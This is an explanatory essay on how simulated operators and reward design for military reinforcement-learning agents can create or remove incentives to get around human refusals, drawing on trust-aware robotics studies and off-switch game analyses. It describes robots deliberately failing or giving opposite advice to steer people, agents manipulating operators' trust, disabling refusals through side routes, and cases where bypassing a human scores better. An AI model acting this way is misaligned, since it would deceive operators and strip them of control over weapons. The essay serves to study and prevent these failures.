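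In an online experiment with 201 people, participants stopped the trust-planning robot 54 per cent less often at the can and 31 per cent less often at the glass than they stopped the comparison robot. In an experiment with a real robot and 20 people, nobody stopped the trust-planning robot at the can, and interventions at the glass fell by 71 per cent. Teams with the trust-planning robot also scored significantly higher in both experiments. Participants did not know that the robot would never fail in these tests. Because it never did, every intervention was unnecessary, and a designer would have wanted fewer.

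In an extended version of the study, *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) refitted the model to data from 222 people, some of whom had watched a robot that often failed. They computed the best plan for a robot that would drop the glass nine times out of ten and could also fail on purpose. In simulation, this robot tried the can first, which revealed how much the person trusted it. If the person let it continue, it deliberately failed with the bottles to make the person more likely to step in at the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, it averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to gain as much trust as possible.

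The same planning method led the robots to reduce interventions when these lost them points and to invite interventions when these saved them points. Both robots influenced people through the order and quality of their ordinary work, without blocking anyone. Hamilton's story about the drone doesn't include this kind of influence. The robots planned with a finished model rather than learning by trial and error, but a combat agent could learn similar behaviour in a simulator whose operator responded to past performance.

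### When the operator refuses, and on what information

A scripted operator first needs a rule for when to refuse. Robotics researchers have written such rules for real people. In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm under operators who stepped in when its motion was likely to cause failure, damage or an unrecoverable departure from the task, and handed back control once the robot could recover. An earlier method cited in *UniIntervene++* bases interventions on how unfamiliar and risky a situation is. For a weapon, the rule might be to refuse an attack if nobody has confirmed the type of target, a protected building is too close, or current orders forbid it.

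The operator also needs information that the agent lacks. If the operator's rule uses only quantities in the agent's input, a mask on the forbidden shots would have the same effect. A real operator is useful largely because of knowledge from elsewhere, such as a call from a hospital. A simulator can represent that knowledge as a label on each target, which the operator reads, perhaps with some error, and the agent does not see. *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arabneydi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) includes decoy attacks among the problems that people and drone-defence agents solve together. If the operator can recognise a decoy and the agent can't, a refusal saves a weapon for a real attacker.

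The simulator stores every true position, so a designer could easily give the simulated operator too much information. In the airport-defence simulator of *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, the radar has a 5 per cent chance of missing the intruder each second. An operator given the intruder's true position instead of the radar's output would make better decisions than any real operator, and an agent trained with that operator would never experience refusals caused by poor information.

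The script also has to account for the form of the request. Palmas intends his drone-defence agent to give operators priority scores or a ranked list of targets. An operator who picks the third target has in effect turned down the first two without explicitly rejecting them. The script has to specify whether this counts as a refusal and whether the agent receives any sign of it.

### Errors and delay

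For errors, a scripted operator could borrow a formula from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a mathematical analysis of when a robot should let a person switch it off. The probability of approval is

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where U is the true value of the action and β measures how error-prone the person is. Take a good shot worth 10 points and a bad one worth −40. With β at 5, the operator approves 88 per cent of good shots and fewer than one bad shot in 1,000. With β at 20, perhaps because of fatigue, the figures are 62 and 12 per cent.

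This formula makes grave mistakes rarer than trivial ones. That is reasonable for an operator who has the facts and is only careless, but it underestimates how often an operator with a wrong display makes grave mistakes. If a hospital is missing from the map, the operator will confidently approve the shot next to it. A realistic script therefore needs errors in what the operator sees as well as in what the operator decides.

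The script needs a separate rule for delay. It can draw a random waiting time for each request while the simulated battle continues, and lengthen the wait when several requests arrive together. It also has to define what happens if no answer comes. An agent may gain by making requests when the operator is busy if silence counts as approval, whereas overloading the operator only loses the agent chances to fire if silence counts as a veto.

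### What follows a refusal

After a refusal, the simulator has to compute the next state. The aircraft may hold fire, or the weapon may lock for a while, and a signal in the agent's input can indicate what happened. The designers also have to decide whether the refusal carries a penalty. Researchers have distributed such penalties in several ways.

*Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) penalises a simulated car only at the moment a person takes the wheel, because the person is responsible for what follows. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) also penalises only the first step of a takeover, but the penalty depends on how far the car's action differs from the person's. It is 0 if the two actions point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The penalty is meant to stop the car from relying on human help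 that will later be absent. A refusal to fire has no such degrees, but a graded penalty could suit an operator who corrects an aircraft's course.

Iavorskaia and colleagues spread the penalty over the steps before the intervention, since the mistake may have begun earlier. If the penalty were 10 and halved with each step back, for example, the last three steps would lose 10, 5 and 2.5 points. The penalties apply only to the first few interventions in an episode, so that they don't outweigh the reward for finishing the task. In tests, this method made training considerably more efficient.

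If such a cap limited a military agent's 17.5-point penalty to the first three refusals, the agent could avoid at most 52.5 points in penalties by preventing refusals, however long the mission lasted. But after the third refusal, further bad proposals would carry no penalty, and an agent that could count its refusals might learn to make its doubtful requests late.

### Whether the agent's conduct can change the answers

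A simple scripted operator applies the same rule throughout, so an agent can get more approvals only by making better requests. But real people respond to what they have seen. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), as in Chen's model, takeovers depend on trust, which depends on how the robot handled earlier incidents.

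Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, use a rule that would be easy to add to a scripted operator. If g is the weight of a person's good experiences with the robot and h the weight of the bad ones, the person follows its advice with an average probability of

g / (g + h)

An operator who starts with g and h both at 2 approves half of all requests. After four sound proposals, each of which adds 1 to g, the approval rate rises to 6/8, or 75 per cent. An agent could therefore get more doubtful targets approved by proposing easy ones first. The table-clearing robot uses the same strategy, but here it may be harmful, because success with easy targets is no evidence that the doubtful ones are legitimate.

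The study, funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, simulates a reconnaissance mission in which a robot scans buildings for threats and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear. Guo and colleagues compared two assumptions about how a person with little trust in the robot behaves. The person either ignores the advice and decides alone or does the opposite of what the robot recommends. Under the second assumption, the robot deliberately gave the opposite of its real advice when trust was low. Guo and colleagues corrected this by adding a bonus for gaining trust and shrinking that bonus as the mission went on, and they report no significant loss in the team's performance.

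The deceptive advice came entirely from an assumption about how a simulated person behaves. If real people don't behave that way, a robot following this plan would give them wrong advice. A combat agent trained with a badly scripted operator could therefore learn to manipulate an operator unlike any real one, with unpredictable effects on the people who later supervise it.

### Ten targets and three refusals

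A small example shows how the parts of a simulator combine to create an incentive or remove one. A mission offers ten targets worth 10 points each, and the operator refuses three of them. The agent can also spend time worth 5 points on some act that keeps refusals from taking effect. The example leaves out discounting and assumes that the algorithm and its records let refusals affect what the agent learns.

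| What the simulator contains | Return without the act | Return with the act |
|---|---|---|
| No operator | 100 | 95 |
| Refusals that nothing can alter | 70 | 65 |
| Refusals that the act prevents | 70 | 95 |
| The same, with a penalty of 30 for the act | 70 | 65 |
| The same, plus another act that costs 10 and carries no penalty | 70 | 90 with the other act |
| Preventable refusals, all correct, with −40 for each wrongly struck target | 70 | −55 |
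| Preventable refusals, with refused targets credited as hits | 100 | 95 |

Without an operator, the act only loses the agent 5 points. The same is true when the operator refuses three targets and nothing can change that. The agent then loses 30 points to refusals, as much as in the next row, so losing many points to vetoes is not enough for training to give it an incentive to perform the act.

Once the act works, the agent recovers the 30 points and loses 5, a net gain of 25. A penalty of 30 points turns that gain into a loss, but the agent can still gain from another act that has the same effect and no penalty, as with the communication tower in Hamilton's story. If that act loses it 10 points, the agent ends with 90. The designers would have to find and penalise every such act, including combinations of moves that look harmless separately.

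The designers can instead change the reward for destroying the refused targets. Suppose the three refusals are correct because the targets are civilian vehicles, and the reward subtracts 40 points for each one the agent destroys. An agent that prevents the refusals and fires at everything gets 70 points for the seven good targets, loses 120 for the other three and loses another 5 for preventing the refusals, for a total of −55. With the operator in place, it gets 70. This works against any way of getting around the operator, including ones the designers haven't thought of.

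The loss for a wrong strike doesn't have to be large to have this effect. If destroying a civilian vehicle earned nothing, the agent would score 65 points by preventing the refusals, compared with 70 otherwise. Preventing them loses 5 points, so it raises the score only if the three refused targets are worth more than 5/3 of a point each. It is essential that the score not count a forbidden target as a success. A larger loss provides a margin in case the agent finds a way to prevent refusals that loses fewer points, and it gives the agent a reason to avoid forbidden targets when it acts alone.

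The last row shows the opposite approach, in which the agent earns as many points for a refused target as for one it hits. It then loses nothing when the operator refuses, and the act again wastes 5 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss a related proposal, from earlier work by Soares and others, to adjust an agent's goals so that it is indifferent to being switched off. Rewarding refused targets has the side effect that bad proposals earn as much as good ones. If the mission also contained five ambulances, the agent would gain 50 points by proposing to attack them, as long as the operator refused every time. It would learn to rely on the operator to catch its worst suggestions, and in real use a tired operator would receive a stream of them.

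Crediting the agent with less than a refused target's full value doesn't solve this. A credit of 8.50 points per refused target is enough to make the act not worth committing, because the agent scores 95 points if it commits the act and 95.50 if it doesn't. But the agent still gains 8.50 points for each ambulance it proposes as a target and nothing for leaving one alone.

Delay can create the same incentive even if the operator never refuses, and a team that considers only refusals would overlook this. If the operator approves all ten targets but the agent loses one point for each wait, the agent gets 90. If the act also ends the waiting, the agent gets 95 by performing it.

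### Mistaken refusals

The −40 penalty for wrong strikes protects the operator's authority only as far as the refusals are correct. Suppose one of the three refusals is a mistake and the target is a legitimate one worth 10 points. If the agent can tell which target that is, it can prevent the refusals, strike the eight legitimate targets and leave the other two alone. It then scores 80 − 5 = 75 points, compared with 70 if it accepts the refusals. If it can't tell them apart and fires at all ten, it scores 80 − 80 − 5 = −5. The operator's mistake is the same in both cases, so the agent's incentive to prevent refusals depends on what it knows about the targets.

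The off-switch game describes this relationship in general terms. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person, U, it doesn't know for certain. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person's decision. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over everything the robot considers possible, and π(U) is the probability that the operator allows the action. In the example with three correct refusals, U is 10 with a probability of 0.7 and −40 with a probability of 0.3, so acting without the operator is worth −5 per target on average. An operator who makes no mistakes approves only the good shots, so waiting for the operator is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The best alternative is to do nothing, which is worth 0, so Δ is 7 points per target.

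Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the person sometimes errs, a robot that is certain of the action's value can only lose by waiting. For example, they say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult should not offer the child an off switch.

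A person whose answers have nothing to do with U is no more use to the robot than a random failure such as a lightning strike. If such an operator approves 70 per cent of shots worth 10 points each, waiting for approval is worth an average of 7 points per target and acting without it is worth 10. Over ten targets, that gives the 70 and 100 points of the earlier example, before subtracting any points lost in preventing the refusals. A simulated operator that refuses at random is a poor choice for training whenever the agent has a way to prevent refusals, because each refusal loses the agent the full value of the shot and never saves it from a mistake.

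Even a fairly unreliable operator can be worth waiting for. With β at 20, the operator approves 62 per cent of the seven good shots and 12 per cent of the three bad ones, so waiting for approval has an expected return of about 29 points. An agent that can't distinguish the targets does best to wait, because it would get −55 by preventing refusals and firing at everything, or 0 by holding fire. An agent that can distinguish them perfectly would get 65 by preventing refusals and firing only at the good targets. Improving an agent's sensors can therefore weaken its reason to accept refusals, even if the operator is as reliable as before.

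Later work supports the emphasis on uncertainty but adds complications. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers a robot that estimates a person's preferences from what the person communicates. If the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences. The paper concludes that designers should avoid learned models that give a single answer with no measure of uncertainty.

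Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files, and it knows whether the code suits the old or the new version of an operating system. Only the user knows which version is installed. All four combinations are equally likely:

| Installed version | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
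|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old version and approve on the new one, for an average of 1 point. Code for the old version never does much harm, so if the assistant runs it without asking and asks only about code for the new version, the average rises to 1.75. The best joint policy therefore bypasses a perfectly rational user some of the time. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person more information can sometimes make the machine defer less.

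This resembles an aircraft whose sensors show things that a distant operator can't see, while the operator knows orders that the aircraft doesn't. In the model, only the outcome has value, not whether a human made the decision, so the result doesn't show that such an agent should fire without asking. Both off-switch games also cover a single decision and assume that asking carries no penalty. Garber and colleagues note that earlier research found this assumption necessary for the original results, which is consistent with the effect of delay in the ten-target example.

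A more important difference for combat agents is that the robot in the off-switch game is built to serve the person's interests and treats a refusal as evidence about those interests. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent maximises whatever score the simulator returns, so refusals are useful to it only if the score includes the harm they prevent. The hidden label on each target therefore has to affect the reward as well as the operator's answer, and the designers have to assign a number to harms that are partly legal or political.

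The simulator can also use this label to handle mistaken refusals, by crediting the agent for a refused target only when the label shows that the refusal was wrong. With one mistake among three refusals, the agent then gets 70 + 10 = 80 points if it accepts the refusals and 75 if it prevents them. Proposing an ambulance earns nothing, since refusing it is correct. Using the label this way removes the example's incentive to prevent refusals without rewarding bad proposals, although no published experiment described here has tested it. Compensating the agent for delay would require a separate credit.

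### Training with an operator or without one

A team that leaves the operator out of the simulation avoids the incentive, because the first of the six conditions behind Hamilton's story is not met. It also avoids the work of scripting a person and the risk of doing so badly. But the agent may respond to a refusal by flying on as if approval were about to come. That may be acceptable if the weapon needs a separate human command and the team thoroughly tests what the agent does when no command arrives.

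Leaving the operator out of training protects less if the agent plans its actions during use. The table-clearing robot did not have to learn by trial and error that people would stop it, because its planning program already included a model of their behaviour. If a military system includes a similar model of its operator, the reward and available actions in its planning program need the same scrutiny as a training simulator.

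Including an operator gives the agent practice at turning away after a refusal, choosing another target, or waiting safely for an answer. The second row of the ten-target table is the most cautious way to do this. The operator refuses, the agent receives a signal of the refusal, and none of the agent's available actions can change the answers or stop them from arriving. This requires that simulated weapons can't hit the operator, messages always get through, and the answers don't depend on trust, workload or how the agent presents the target.

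Each of these restrictions makes the simulation less realistic. Radio links fail, and an agent may need practice at flying without one. A team could let links fail at times the agent can't influence and treat silence as a refusal, so that the agent never gains extra shots by losing contact. It could also keep the more realistic operator, with trust and limited attention, for tests after training. A frozen policy can't learn from such tests, but a team that kept picking the version with the fewest refusals would bring back some of the pressure to avoid them.

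If the agent's conduct can influence the operator during training, the number of refusals is a misleading measure of progress. Suppose refusals fall from three per mission to one. The agent may have stopped proposing two of the bad targets, as the designers want, or it may still propose all three and get two approved. The hidden labels distinguish these cases because they show what share of bad proposals the operator approves, which rises only in the second case. A team could monitor that share throughout training and stop if it rises.

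An agent that proposes shots to a person will regularly be refused, so practice with refusals seems worth the extra care. If the agent only flies the aircraft while other software and people handle the weapon, a team could reasonably train it without an operator and rely on tests. A realistic simulated operator requires data on people, in addition to the hours that any live supervision takes. Chen and colleagues needed 76 participants for a task with five objects on a table, and their trust-based model fitted people's choices only slightly better than one that ignored trust. Neither model fitted closely, because individuals differed so much. Decisions about weapons involve higher stakes and far more kinds of situation, and the people whose refusals matter are trained operators, who are harder to recruit than online volunteers.
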